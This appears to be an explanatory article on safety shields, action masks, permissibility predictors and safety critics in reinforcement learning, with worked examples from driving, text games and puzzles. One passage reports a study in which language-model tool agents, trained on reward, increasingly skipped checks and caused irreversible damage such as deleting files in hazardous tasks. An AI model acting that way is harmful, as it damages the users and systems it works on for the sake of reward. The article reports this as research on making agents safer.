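# Learned Action-Permissibility Predictors for Safer Reinforcement Learning

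## What is a permissibility predictor, and what is it for?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well. Some of the actions it tries do damage. A permissibility predictor is a second trained model that takes a situation and a candidate action and outputs whether the agent may carry out that action. Engineers use it to block harmful actions before the agent has learned to avoid them, and often also to save training time by ruling out unproductive ones.

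In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) had an agent steer a simulated car around a track. The car's position across the road, δ, ranges from −1 at the right edge to 1 at the left edge, with 0 at the centre. When δ is below −0.5, the car is near the right edge and steering further right is impermissible. Politowicz and colleagues wrote this rule by hand, so it illustrates what a predictor should output but is not evidence that a model could learn the rule.

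### How the agent learns

At each step the agent observes a state s (the car's position, angle and speed), picks an action a (a steering value), receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Together these form a transition. An episode is a finite sequence of transitions. In the lane task it ends when the car leaves the road or after about 5,000 steps (two laps). The reward is 0 for each step on the road and −200 for leaving it. The policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. For each state, it may give a single action or a probability for each possible action. As Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is a high return rather than a high next reward. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

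The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Value-based methods learn action values and use them to choose actions. In Q-learning, the standard example, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. After each transition, it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimated value. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values with a neural network. It also stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so each transition can be used in many updates.

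Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run the current policy, then make actions that led to good returns more likely and actions that led to bad returns less likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these methods suit continuous actions like a steering angle, but their estimates are noisy and learning can be slow.

Both families depend on exploration, which means taking actions whose value the agent does not yet know. In the simplest method, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best.

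### Why a penalty comes too late

The −200 penalty eventually keeps the car on the road, but it cannot work the first time because of how Q-learning updates its values.

Suppose the estimates sit in a table and all start at zero. While the car stays on the road, every reward is 0, every target is 0 + γ·0, and no estimate changes. At δ = −0.9, steering right and steering left still have the same estimated value. When the car finally goes off the road, only the estimate for the last action in the last state changes, dropping from 0 to −20 with a learning rate of 0.1. The estimate for the step before doesn't change, because its target uses the best next action, and the other steering values in the last state are still at zero. If the car was already sliding too fast for any steering to save it, the agent must crash from that state once with every steering value, or five times if there are five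 settings, before the estimate for the previous step can drop. A neural network needs fewer crashes because each one also changes the estimates for similar states, but it still needs at least one.

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), García and Fernández define error states as those that end an episode with damage to the agent or to anything else. They point out that an agent exploring at random, without prior knowledge of the task, has to visit an error state before it can label it undesirable.

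The mistakes also continue after the first few. Near the right edge, an ε-greedy agent with five steering settings, two of them to the right, and ε = 0.1 will steer right at random on 4% of its steps, even after it has learned not to. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a slippery cliff world with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava. The unprotected agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Agents behind a shield, a component that stops or replaces unsafe actions, rarely did. That shield was an exact rule computed from a model of the environment, so the comparison is evidence about penalties, not about learned predictors. A harsher penalty than −1 would probably have made the unprotected agent more careful, but only after its first slip.

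Even a cleverer learner cannot reliably avoid the first mistake without help. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) discuss the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two available actions has unbounded positive reward, the other has unbounded negative reward, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so the agent can only guess. Any guarantee therefore needs some further assumption, such as a known safety rule, a mentor to ask, or a fallback action that is always safe. Liaw and Plaut assume that the agent can always abstain, that it already has a policy that does well on familiar inputs, and that similar inputs bring similar rewards. They prove that even under these assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee good results if every input is far from the familiar ones.

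This limit also applies to a permissibility predictor that learns only from the agent's own crashes. Unlike the penalty, however, a predictor can also learn from a person's labels, logs from an earlier agent, or a simulator before the agent takes its first step. It also controls behaviour more strictly, because random exploration will sometimes pick an action with a low Q-value but cannot pick a blocked one.

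### A function separate from the policy

The predictor is a function f(s,a) that outputs 1 if the agent may take action a in state s, and 0 if not. Some versions instead output a probability of harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The predictor has its own parameters and training labels, separate from the policy's. For the car at δ = −0.7, f should be 0 for every right turn and 1 for going straight or turning left. The policy must still learn which of the remaining actions is best. Politowicz and colleagues stress that shields in general prevent unsafe actions during learning but do not guarantee that the agent will ever solve the task.

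Because of this separation, the proposed action, which the policy chose, can differ from the executed action, which reached the environment. In the lane task, the hand-written rule flips the sign of a forbidden steering value, so a proposed −0.3 becomes an executed 0.3. When there are only a few possible actions, a program can instead evaluate f on all of them before the policy chooses and give the policy a mask, a list of yes-or-no values marking which actions it may choose.

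A trained predictor will sometimes label a permissible action impermissible (a wrong block) or an impermissible action permissible (a miss). Which error dominates depends largely on how it treats unlabelled cases. Politowicz and colleagues count an action as permissible unless someone knows it is not. This lets an agent discover a better route across unknown ground, but also lets it take a dangerous one, such as over a cliff. García and Fernández chose the opposite default. Their agent stores the situations it has already handled, and if the current state is further than a set distance from all of them, the risk function returns 1 and the agent falls back on a safe baseline behaviour.

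Better engineering does not remove that tension. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates three goals a designer might have: a final policy that meets a safety threshold, a high reward, and few violations during training. It notes that the third goal conflicts with the other two, because cautious exploration can miss a faster or even safer route. A permissibility predictor mainly reduces violations during training.

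### Three meanings of "impermissible"

Researchers use the same methods for actions that are bad in quite different ways, and results for one kind of bad action do not carry over to another.

An action is invalid if the environment rejects it. A chess program cannot move a pinned knight, and a car cannot turn its wheels past the mechanical stop. Validity changes with the state, and the rules of the environment usually supply exact labels. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes masking invalid actions as standard in robotic assembly, combinatorial optimization and strategy games. Its agents train behind an exact mask, and a learned validity classifier replaces the mask only at test time. This is a much easier setting than one where an agent must learn which actions are dangerous by taking them.

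An action can be valid, meaning that the environment accepts it, and still be unsafe because it leads to harm. Steering right at δ = −0.95 is one example. No rulebook lists all such actions, and often they can be labeled unsafe only once the harm occurs.

An action may also be unable to lead to an optimal result. If the reward counted distance covered, weaving from side to side on an empty road would be valid and harmless but would rule out the best score. Labelling such actions requires a good deal of prior knowledge about the solution. *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) applies such knowledge to scheduling cars for painting. Its masks can keep only valid actions, only provably optimal ones, or only those that a rule of thumb suggests.

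The labels are easy to conflate. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) groups "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe" actions together as the things masks exclude, but the consequences of an error differ a lot between them. Missing an invalid action typically wastes a step, while missing an unsafe one can wreck the car. And if the predictor wrongly blocks the only action that leads to the best result, the agent will never reach that result, however long it trains.

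### Judging after the action, or before it

The third meaning of "permissibility" comes from work on speeding up training. *Knowledge-Guided Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mazumder et al., 2022) defines an action as not permissible in a state if it can never lead to an optimal solution, so the agent should not keep trying it. Mazumder and others had introduced the idea at a 2018 workshop, where they applied it to autonomous driving. The 2022 paper distinguishes two types of permissibility by when it becomes known whether an action is permissible.

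Type 1 permissibility is a function f₁(s,a,s′), so the agent can tell whether an action was permissible only after performing it and seeing the new state. For example, if the car steers and moves from δ = −0.6 to −0.7, it has moved towards the edge, so the action was impermissible. Type 2 permissibility is a function f₂(s,a), which the agent can evaluate before acting. At δ = −0.6, it can rule out any right turn before steering.

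Both types help speed up training, because an agent that recognizes a useless action after one attempt can stop repeating it. For safety, however, a predictor that blocks actions has to be Type 2. Politowicz and colleagues drop Type 1 because it requires the agent to have already entered a state that may be unsafe.

Type 1 is still useful as a source of labels. Verdicts reached after the action, collected over many transitions, are the training data a model needs to predict whether an action is permissible in a similar state before the agent takes it. Politowicz and colleagues, who specified their own rules by hand, name this kind of supervised learning as future work.

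### One set for harmful and useless actions

Mazumder's definition concerns optimality and does not mention harm. Politowicz and colleagues extend it by putting both kinds of bad action into one set. Write A_unsafe(s) for the unsafe actions in state s and A_np(s) for the non-permissible ones in the original sense. The joint set is their union:

A_unp(s) = A_unsafe(s) ∪ A_np(s)

An action outside this set is safe and may still lead to an optimal result. The shield checks whether the proposed action is in the set and, if so, replaces it. It does not need to predict the next state.

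Politowicz and colleagues claim that every unsafe action is also non-optimal, so a single notion of a bad action covers both, and blocking bad actions never rules out an optimal one. This requires assuming that every unsafe action earns the minimum possible reward and ends the episode, and that every transition that is not a failure earns more than the minimum. An agent that acts unsafely then collects the worst reward and has no chance to make up for it, so they conclude that the action cannot be part of an optimal policy.

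That conclusion needs slightly more than the assumption provides. Suppose a designer gives the car a reward of −1 per step, to make it hurry, and −50 for leaving the road. Leaving the road earns the minimum reward and ends the episode, as the assumption requires. But with γ = 0.99, the value Politowicz and colleagues used, 5,000 steps of careful driving give a return of about −100, while driving straight off the road gives −50, so the optimal policy is to crash. Their three test environments avoid this problem because non-failing steps never earn a negative reward. In general, the penalty for failing must be worse than the discounted return from continuing.

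The lane rule fits the assumption only loosely. A right turn at δ = −0.6 neither earns −200 nor ends the episode, and a car that drifts slightly to the right at that point and then corrects itself still finishes with a return of 0, the best possible. The rule therefore forbids some actions that, on the strict definition, are neither failures nor suboptimal. It works as a safety margin around the harm, and an engineer has to judge how wide that margin should be.

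The assumption fails more seriously when a harmful shortcut earns more reward than safe behavior. Suppose the car gains 5 points by cutting across the verge on the right, but once in a hundred times it hits someone there and gets −200 instead. The expected gain is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 200 = 2.95, against 0 for staying on the road, so the shortcut is both unsafe and optimal. A model trained to recognize actions that cannot lead to the best result would label the shortcut permissible, which is correct under that definition.

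Politowicz and colleagues restrict their analysis to deterministic environments, so their claims don't cover occasional accidents of this kind, which are common enough in other environments. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that carry out harmless requests with tools, for instance by changing or deleting files. Their benchmark SafeTask has 1,295 tasks that the agent can either complete directly or check first, which slightly reduces its reward. In about 12% of episodes, a hidden hazard makes the direct route likely to cause irreversible damage. Across this and two other benchmarks, average reward was higher when the agent acted directly than when it checked, even though every harmful episode was one in which it had acted directly. Training reinforced acting directly. On SafeTask, the model Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of the hazardous episodes before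 training and 99.7% afterwards. On another benchmark, CAPE-Bench, its rate rose from 31.2% to 86.3%. These experiments used only reward, without a permissibility predictor or hand-written rule.

Dong and colleagues tried raising the penalty, multiplying negative rewards by 4 and by 8, but most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation. Part of the reason is specific to their training method, GRPO, which runs the same task several times and scores each run relative to the group's average and spread. As the penalty grows, the score of a single disastrous run in a group of eight approaches −√7, about −2.6, and cannot fall further. Dong and colleagues grant that with raw rewards a larger penalty could make the agent favour checking. In the car example, a penalty of 400 would not stop the car from taking the shortcut, but a penalty of 600 would, because it lowers the expected gain from using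 the verge to −1.05. To set a large enough penalty, the designer has to know in advance how rare the accident is and how much reward the shortcut brings.

Under the joint definition, someone can still write the shortcut into A_unsafe by hand, and the shield will block it, though the agent will then get a lower average reward than an unshielded one. Politowicz and colleagues hoped to save human effort by not requiring the set to be complete, because they expected the agent to generalize from bad experiences to states the set leaves out. This fails when the shortcut increases reward, because the agent's experiences in those states are mostly good and it generalizes in the wrong direction. A predictor meant for safety therefore needs labels that record harm separately from reward.

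## How is the predictor trained to label actions?

Training a permissibility predictor is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program adjusts a model until its outputs match the known answers for many examples. Each example is a state and an action, and the answer, called a label, is 1 if the action is permissible and 0 if it is not. Labeling is easiest when the label is available right after the step, as when a game rejects a command or a car moves closer to the edge of the road. Harm that appears many steps later needs other methods, and some projects get their labels from a person watching the agent.

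### From transitions to a classifier

After each step the program stores a record (s, a, y): the state, the executed action and the label. It sets some records aside for testing and trains a binary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two groups, on the rest. The classifier outputs p, its estimate of the probability that action a is permissible in state s. The usual measure of its error on one record is the cross-entropy loss:

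L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the predictor outputs p = 0.9 for a permissible action, the loss is 0.11. For an impermissible action, the loss is 2.30 at p = 0.9 and 4.61 at p = 0.99, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training adjusts the model's parameters on batches of records to lower the average loss. The average is lowest when p matches the actual share of permissible actions among similar records, so engineers can read p as a probability.

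A visited state usually yields a label for one action only. At δ = −0.7 the car from the lane task has, say, five steering settings. It executes one and finds out what that one does. By then it is somewhere else, and a real car cannot get back to exactly the same position, angle and speed to try the other four. (A simulator that can restore saved states can, at about five times the cost.)

How much this matters for the loss depends on the layout of the model. Ardon, Pozanco and colleagues (2022), in *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, feed the state and the action in together and get one number out, so each record is a normal training example. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, feed in only the state and get one output per action. This is convenient with a thousand actions, because a single pass scores them all,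 but each record then has a label for just one of the outputs. The program has to apply the loss to that output and leave out the rest. With cross-entropy this looks like

L = −Σ_b 1[b = a] · [y log p_b + (1 − y) log(1 − p_b)]

where the sum runs over all actions b, and the factor 1[b = a] is 1 for the executed action and 0 for every other.

The loss leaves out the actions the agent did not try, because filling in their missing labels with either 0 or 1 would cause errors. Suppose the agent tries the five settings equally often in some state, and each time the program records 0 for the four it did not try. A harmless setting is then labeled 1 in a fifth of the records and 0 in the rest, so its output settles near 0.2 and the predictor blocks it. If the program fills in 1 instead, the output for a dangerous setting settles near 0.8 and the predictor allows it. When the missing labels are left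 out, the model's output for an untried action depends on what it learned from similar states where the agent did try it. The outputs also share the network's earlier layers, so training on a record of one action can still change the outputs for the others, sometimes in the wrong direction.

Testing the predictor on held-out records shows whether the training worked. Each episode should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Consecutive steps of a drive are nearly identical, so if they are divided between the two sets, the test mostly measures memorization. Even with this split, the test covers only actions the agent executed, and it misses more actions once the predictor starts blocking some.

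### Accuracy and the blocking threshold

Suppose the held-out set contains 1,000 actions, of which 10 are unsafe. A model that labels every action "permissible" is 99% accurate but misses all 10 unsafe actions.

A trained predictor outputs a risk, 1 − p, for each action, and an engineer chooses the blocking threshold above which the program blocks the action. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might look like this:

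| Rule | Unsafe actions caught | Misses | Wrong blocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "permissible" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Block if risk is above 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 99.1% |
| Block if risk is above 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 22 | 97.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the number of unsafe actions let through from four to one, but wrongly blocks 17 more harmless actions. The lower threshold has the worst accuracy in the table, but accuracy counts a miss and a wrong block as equally bad, which is rarely appropriate. The lower threshold is better if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a wrong block.

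If the predicted risks are accurate, the best threshold follows from the two costs. Letting an action through costs, on average, its risk r times the cost of a miss, C_miss. Blocking it costs (1 − r) times the cost of a wrong block, C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

r > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

A threshold of 0.5 treats a crash and a needless block as equally bad. If a crash is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.01. With only 10 unsafe examples, it's hard to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so a threshold that low will be rough.

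The rarity of unsafe actions also makes training harder. On data with 1% unsafe actions, a model that ignores its input and always outputs p = 0.99 has an average loss of 0.056, against 0.69 for a model that always outputs 0.5. Most of each batch pushes the model towards "permissible", and the few unsafe records have little influence. Ardon and colleagues point out that the imbalance gets worse as training goes on, because the policy learns to avoid bad actions and the classifier filters out more of them. They sample records with a weight inversely proportional to the size of their class, so that each batch contains about equal numbers of unsafe and permissible records.

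Rebalancing raises the predictor's risk estimates, so it changes which actions a given threshold blocks. In the example, each unsafe record would be drawn 99 times as often as a safe one, which multiplies the odds of harm in the training data by 99. An action with a true risk of 1% then gets an output near 50%, so a threshold of 0.5 in effect blocks every action that is riskier than average. This does little damage in a maze where half of all moves run into a wall, but it can wrongly block many actions when only one in a hundred is dangerous. The engineer can correct the outputs for the reweighting or choose the threshold on held-out data with the original proportions of safe and unsafe records.

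### Labels from a rule applied after the step

The Type 1 verdicts of Mazumder et al., which are available once the next state is known, can serve as labels for training a Type 2 predictor. In the lane task, a program can label every step, recording 0 whenever the car has moved towards the nearer edge. An episode of 5,000 steps then gives 5,000 labels, and the only human effort is writing the rule.

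A rule like this is easier to write than one that predicts what an action will do, since it only has to describe what just happened. But it can still mislabel actions. If the car is already sliding to the right at δ = −0.6 and the agent steers left, the car may end up at −0.65 anyway. The rule marks the left turn as impermissible, although it was the best action available. It would mark every other action in that state as impermissible too, so a classifier trained on these labels would leave the agent with no permitted action there. A better rule would check whether the car's sideways speed towards the edge fell.

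The opposite error, labelling an unsafe action as permissible, is harder to repair because the rule looks only one step ahead. A car that enters a bend too fast may still be near the centre of the road after the step that made leaving it unavoidable. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a shield built from their hand-written rules also guarantees safety for only one step, and cannot help an agent that turns too late to overcome the vehicle's momentum.

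Mazumder et al. built permissibility knowledge into two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, combined it with a "virtual stopping strategy", and report that the guidance can "markedly" speed up training. Their abstract gives no figure for the speed-up and does not define virtual stopping. The reported speed-up is not evidence about safety.

### Labels from the environment's own rejections

Some environments tell the agent when an action was no good. In *Zork*, a text adventure from the late 1970s, the player types commands such as "open mailbox", and the program's parser, which interprets them, prints a refusal if a command makes no sense in the current situation. Zahavy and colleagues turned these refusals into a learned predictor, the action-elimination network. They combined two signals, a flag for commands the parser could not interpret and replies such as "you cannot take that", into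 one elimination signal e, which is 1 if the game rejected the action and 0 otherwise. (This is the reverse of y, so the network's output is a risk.)

The agent could have learned to avoid such commands from reward alone, but very slowly. If a rejected command changes nothing and earns nothing, it only wastes one step, so its value is (1 − γ)V below that of the best action, where V is the value of the state. Distinguishing two values that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples for each state and action. Substituting ε = (1 − γ)V gives 1/(V²(1 − γ)⁵), and with γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is 10¹⁰. The refusal signal, by contrast, arrives immediately and requires no estimate of future reward. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) compares the method with its own and notes that the signal changes the set of available actions but not the Q-values.

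Zahavy and colleagues trained the elimination network alongside a deep Q-network. Each state describes the room and the player's inventory in up to 65 words, and each word is represented by 300 numbers. The input combines the last four states, for a total of 78,000 numbers. The network has one output per command. Its loss is the squared error (e − E(s,a))², applied only to the output for the executed command.

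They do not eliminate a command simply because this output is high, since early in training it may rest on one or two attempts. At regular intervals the program takes the activations of the network's last hidden layer, φ(s), as a fixed summary of the state. For each command it then fits a separate linear regression from φ(s) to the elimination signal, using only the records in which the agent tried that command. With λ as a small constant that stabilises the fit and I as the identity matrix, the calculation is

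V_a = λI + Σ φφᵀ,  θ_a = V_a⁻¹ Σ φe

The estimated risk is θ_aᵀφ(s), and the uncertainty around it is √(β φ(s)ᵀV_a⁻¹φ(s)), which shrinks as the agent tries the command in more states like the current one. The program eliminates the command only if

θ_aᵀφ(s) − √(β φ(s)ᵀV_a⁻¹φ(s)) > ℓ

so even the low end of the estimate has to exceed the threshold ℓ. In the experiments β was 0.5 and ℓ was 0.6.

A simplified case shows how cautious this is. Suppose φ is a single feature that always equals 1, λ is 1, and the game rejects the command every time. After n attempts, the estimate is n/(n + 1) and the uncertainty is √(0.5/(n + 1)). The estimate alone passes 0.6 after two rejections. The estimate minus the uncertainty is 0.590 after six rejections and 0.625 after seven, so the agent has to try the command seven times before the program removes it. A command the agent has never tried has an estimate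 of 0, so it always stays available.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set as high as desired, this rule never eliminates a valid action, and that Q-learning on the remaining actions still converges to their optimal values. They also prove that the agent tries an invalid action at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times, where u is the lowest rate at which the game rejects truly invalid commands. With u = 1 and the experimental settings, the limit is 13 attempts. The proof requires the expected signal to be a linear function of φ(s), which holds only approximately for features that a neural network has learned. It also uses a β that grows slowly when the signal is noisy, but the experiments kept β fixed.

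The guarantee rules out wrong blocks but allows repeated misses, which are the more serious error for safety. Repeated misses are acceptable when each one wastes a turn in a text game, but not when one can destroy a car. An engineer could add the uncertainty to the estimate instead of subtracting it, which would block an action until there was good evidence that it was harmless. In the simplified case, an untried action would then score 0.71 and stay blocked, so the agent could never try it and collect that evidence.

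The learned predictor helped in the game. In a quest to find and open a jewelled egg, with 309 possible commands and episodes of 100 steps, the agent with elimination learned considerably faster than a plain deep Q-network. Both agents solved the quest well when there were fewer commands or longer episodes. In a harder quest, to find a troll underground, the agent with elimination chose among 215 commands and did about as well as an agent whose list the experimenters had cut by hand to 35. This comparison is one of the more useful in the field because it tests a learned predictor against a nearly ideal hand-written one on the same task.

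On the full game of *Zork*, Zahavy and colleagues averaged the best score from each of five runs. With 131 commands taken from a walkthrough, the agent scored 39 after a million steps, against 13.5 for an earlier system with about 150 commands. With 1,227 commands it scored 16, against 8.8 for an earlier system with about 500, and it did not improve with another million steps. The maximum score is 350, so knowing which commands the game will accept evidently solves only a small part of it.

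### Labels from comparing two states

Many environments don't print a message when an action can't be performed. Ardon and colleagues label actions in these environments by comparing the state before and after the action. If nothing changed, the action was inapplicable, like walking into a wall or trying to open a door without the key. Their general definition allows for small differences, so an action is inapplicable if the distance between the two states always stays below some small value. In the experiments, which used small deterministic grid worlds, the program checked whether the images before and after the action were identical.

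The agent learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and the classifier trained on the same records as the policy. The mask excluded any action that the classifier gave a probability below 0.5 of being applicable. The program ignored the mask on half of all steps, chosen at random. This gave the classifier examples of both applicable and inapplicable actions, and it let the agent rediscover good actions that the classifier had wrongly blocked.

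Over five runs, the agent with the classifier took fewer inapplicable actions than plain PPO and learned faster. In one of the grids, the classifier identified every wall correctly. In separate runs with a perfect hand-written mask, the gain was larger in a world with a key and a door, where the mask removed 74% of state–action pairs, than in a world where it removed 36%. When Ardon and colleagues supplied rules for only some actions and let the classifier learn the others, the agent did better than with either the partial rules or the classifier alone.

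A classifier trained in the maze also sped up learning in the key-and-door world, and vice versa. Reusing the old policy did badly because it still headed for the old goal. A label that depends on the environment and not on the reward stays correct when the goal changes, provided the two worlds share actions and the visual features that make those actions fail. This is a reason to keep the predictor separate from the policy, and it should also apply to labels for harm.

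The labelling rule does not work for identifying harmful actions. Driving off a cliff changes the state a great deal, so the rule would label it applicable. Ardon and colleagues themselves distinguish inapplicable actions from forbidden actions and actions that end the episode. The rule can also fail when the environment changes on its own or is only partly visible. If a clock were running in the corner of the image, every frame would differ and the rule would label every action applicable. Ignoring the mask half the time is tolerable only because bumping into a wall does no damage.

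### Labels when the rules are known but the state is hard to read

Sometimes an engineer knows which actions the rules forbid, but the agent receives only pixels. In Sudoku, for example, a player may not write a 1 in a row that already contains a 1. A program can check this rule if it is given the digits on the board, but not if it is given only a photograph of handwritten digits. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses hand-written rules and learns only how to read the state, so its experiments test neither a fully learned predictor nor a fully hand-written one.

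The engineer supplies a list of propositions, such as "cell (1,2) contains a 1"; a precondition for each action, stating which propositions must be true or false; and a domain constraint that excludes impossible boards, such as boards with two digits in one cell. A neural network takes the image and produces a probability for each possible description m of the board. It does this through a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a circuit of AND and OR gates compiled from the domain constraint, which gives impossible descriptions a probability of exactly zero. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of propositions and constraints, but the program compiles it only once, and each later query takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

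The probability that an action is permissible is the total probability of all the descriptions in which its precondition φ_a holds:

P(a|s) = Σ Pr(m|s), summed over every m that satisfies φ_a

After each step, the program labels the executed action without human input, setting y = 1 if neither the old nor the new state violates the constraint and y = 0 otherwise. The loss is the cross-entropy between y and the predictor's output P(a|s) for that action.

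Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a smudged cell contains a 1 and a 30% chance that it contains a 2. The agent writes a 1 beside it, an action the network rated 30% likely to be permissible, and the board now violates the rules. The loss pushes the network towards classifying the smudge as a 1. This lowers the predicted permissibility of writing a 1 anywhere else in the same row or column and raises it for a 2. One label for one action has therefore corrected the predictions for several others. A classifier with a separate label for each action would need many more examples to generalise in this way.

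Han and colleagues tested this by training two agents on a single bad transition. PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalizes violations, became less likely to repeat the action in that transition, while the neuro-symbolic agent became less likely to take four related actions.

To build the mask, the program takes the most likely description of the board and blocks every action whose precondition is false in it. It has no adjustable blocking threshold, so if the smudge had a 45% chance of being a 1, the program would read it as a 2 and allow the agent to write a 1 beside it. That risk is acceptable in a puzzle, but where a violation does real harm, an engineer could instead apply a stricter threshold to P(a|s), which the method already computes for training.

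Han and colleagues measured the share of training episodes with at least one violation across 16 puzzle tasks (Sudoku, Sudoku with handwritten digits, placing chess queens so that none attacks another, and colouring graphs). Their agent's rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%. On the largest board with handwritten digits, which has 125 possible actions, its rate was 2.5%, compared with 100% for PPO and 53.7% for PLPG, an earlier method that learns soft masks. With ten queens, the rates were 1.5% for their agent, 100% for PPO and 98.2% for PLPG. Their agent had little advantage on the smallest ordinary Sudoku, where PPO-Lagrangian reached the same reward with violations in 0.7% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for their agent.

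Part of this advantage comes from the rules themselves, which plain PPO did not have, but rules alone are not enough. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network that could produce contradictory readings of the board, the policy became highly unstable. The remaining violations were most frequent at the start, before the network could read the board. Even when an engineer has written down every rule, the agent has to break some of them to generate the first labels of 0. Pretraining the network on labelled images would probably remove many of those early violations. Han and colleagues leave open what happens when the rules are incomplete or wrong.

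## How can it flag actions whose harm comes later?

The labels described so far come from a single step, but many accidents become unavoidable before the step on which they happen. Suppose a car is driving at a wall and needs three full steps of braking to stop. If it is still at full speed with two steps left, it will hit the wall whatever the agent does. The crash became unavoidable when the agent kept driving with three steps left. That action caused no collision on the next step, so a one-step rule labels it permissible and records a 0 only for the last action, which brings the car into the wall.

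A classifier trained on labels that mark only the last action before a crash blocks the agent too late, when braking and accelerating both end in a crash. More data doesn't help, because each new crash adds a label in the same wrong place. An engineer could mark the last ten actions before each crash as impermissible, but ten may be too few for a lorry and too many for a robot arm. This rule would also mark braking as impermissible if it came too late to prevent the crash.

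### The recursion behind a safety critic

A safety critic is a model that estimates the probability of later harm after an action, given how the agent behaves afterwards. It needs one signal from the environment, c′, which is 1 if the state after the action is a failure and 0 otherwise. Either the failure comes at the next step, or the agent survives that step and fails later:

P(failure) = P(failure at the next step) + P(survival of the next step) × P(failure later, given survival)

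The last factor is the same quantity again, one step on. Write Q_risk for the critic's output, a′ for the action the policy picks in the next state s′, and E for the average over possible next states and actions. Then

Q_risk(s,a) = E[c′ + (1 − c′) · γ · Q_risk(s′,a′)]

The factor 1 − c′ ends the calculation at a failure, because the episode stops there. The discount γ makes distant failures count for less. With γ = 1, the output would be a plain probability.

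Training resembles deep Q-learning, with failures in place of rewards. The program draws a stored transition, uses a slowly updated copy of the network to compute a target from the right-hand side of the equation, and moves the critic's output towards that target. The first pass raises the estimate for the last action before a crash, and later passes over the same records raise the estimates for earlier actions. One recorded crash can therefore change the estimates for the whole approach to the wall. Reward-based Q-learning needs more crashes to do the same, because its target uses the best next action.

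Suppose a car always keeps driving at the wall, and γ = 0.9. The last action leads straight to failure and scores 1. The action before it scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the one before that scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a blocking threshold of 0.85, the program allows the action that scores 0.81 and blocks the next one. By then only two steps remain and the car needs three to avoid the wall, so it crashes even though the critic predicted the crash correctly. A threshold of 0.8 would have blocked the action that scores 0.81, when the car still had three steps left.

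In general, if avoiding the harm takes n steps, the threshold has to be below γⁿ⁻¹. The exponent depends on which state is checked for failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) checks the next state, as in the equation above. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) checks the current state, so the last action before a crash scores γ and the three values become 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9. Copying a threshold from one design to the other therefore shifts every warning by one step.

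A discounted score also combines how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. In the example, 0.81 could mean a certain crash in three steps or an 81% chance of a crash on the next one. The cost formula for choosing a threshold assumes a true probability, so it can't be applied unchanged to a discounted score. Raising γ towards 1 would bring the score closer to a probability and lengthen the warning, but it can also make the score less precise about where the danger is. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted their critics over maps of navigation tasks and found that when γ was too high, the predicted risk spread across the whole map and safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart.

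### The estimate depends on what the agent does next

The calculation above assumed that the car never brakes, but the risk of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose the car has four steps remaining and keeps driving for one more. If the policy always brakes on the following step, the risk of that action is 0. If the policy never brakes, the risk is 0.9³, or 0.73. If the policy brakes on the following step half the time and otherwise never brakes, the risk is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.81) = 0.36.

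Designers therefore have to choose which policy the critic's predictions should be based on. Srinivasan and colleagues warn against training the critic on all of the agent's past experience. Early experience includes a lot of random behaviour, so even a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They define the critic for a policy whose actions the critic itself filters, and improve the two together. In their code, however, they drew the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy when computing the training targets, because the early critic predicted that most actions would fail and would have rejected most of the safe ones. The resulting critic should err towards caution, since its targets assume a more reckless policy than the one the agent follows.

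The estimate can also go out of date. A critic trained while a robot walks slowly estimates the risks of walking slowly, but a stumble that is harmless at that speed may cause a fall when the robot walks faster.

### Learned critics in practice

*Safety-guided deep reinforcement learning via online gaussian process estimation* (Fan and Li, 2019) proposed guiding exploration with a value function for a safety cost. Three designs from 2020 used this idea to filter individual actions with learned predictors. They differ mainly in where the failures come from and what happens after an action is flagged.

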